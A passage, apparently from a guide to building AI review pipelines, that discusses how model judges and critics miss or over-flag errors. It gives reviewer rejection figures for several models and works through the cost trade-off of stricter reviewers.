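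These checks are less useful if the writer chooses them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model acting as judge accepted a wrong answer. One task used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. In at least 89% of these cases on ARC, the judge adopted the proposed rule and went through the proposer's examples, but did not check the rule against the grid that would have tested it. In 35% to 70% of such cases on another task, depending on the models, the judge ran only the test cases that the proposer or critic had published.

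When critics endorsed a wrong answer, they had usually accepted the proposer's framing of the problem without checking it. A pipeline should therefore include some tests that the writer has never seen.

Outside checks also cover only part of what makes work good. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator of the music program was less useful for judging how the music sounded. For a research idea or an essay, checking the facts and sources may be the only test available.

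### The cost of scepticism

A reviewer can catch more flaws by rejecting more solutions, including correct ones. Tanveer's experiment shows this well because all the reviewers assessed the same 100 solutions, 48 wrong and 52 correct.

| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, reviewing itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
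| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of its own correct solutions, which is the opposite of self-preference. Its strictness did not lead to more repairs. Gpt-oss rejected fewer solutions, and its rejections were nearly always correct. Its record may be slightly overstated, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so Gemini may have objected to steps it couldn't see.

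As the writer, Gemini kept its original answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. In the other three cases, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If it had done so in all 18 cases, its final score would have been 43 (52 + 9 − 18), lower than with no review. An overcritical reviewer therefore does more harm when the writer is more likely to change its answer when criticized.

Harsh reviewers can also block good work. On another problem in *ProofCouncil*, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees judged the result correct apart from minor revisions. The same system was too lenient on a different problem, where it accepted a wrong proof that relied on a claim its references did not support.

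Whether a stricter reviewer is worth using depends on the relative cost of these mistakes. Suppose that 30 of 100 items are flawed. An ordinary reviewer passes 18 of the flawed items and all 70 sound ones, while a sceptical reviewer passes only 6 flawed items but wrongly rejects 7 sound ones. The sceptical reviewer prevents 12 missed flaws at the cost of 7 false rejections. Ignoring the price of the reviews themselves, it is worth using if

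12 × cost of a missed flaw > 7 × cost of a false rejection

A missed flaw must therefore do more than 7/12 (about 58%) as much harm as a false rejection. This condition is easily met if the flaw is a security hole and a false rejection only leads to a few minutes of rereading. It may not be met if the flaw is an awkward sentence and each rejection leads to a long rewrite.

Whether a sceptical reviewer is worthwhile also depends on how much of the work is flawed. Suppose the reviewers' error rates stay the same, but only 5 of the 100 items are flawed. The sceptical reviewer then prevents 2 missed flaws on average and wrongly rejects 9.5 sound items, so it is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does at least 4.75 times as much harm as a false rejection. As writers improve, the same level of scepticism can start to do more harm than good.

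These figures are for a single review. The sceptical reviewer still passes one flawed item in five, and if the writer can't fix a flaw, the chance of a wrong approval grows with every extra round. Limiting the number of rounds and having a person decide what to do with work that still hasn't passed would prevent some of these approvals.
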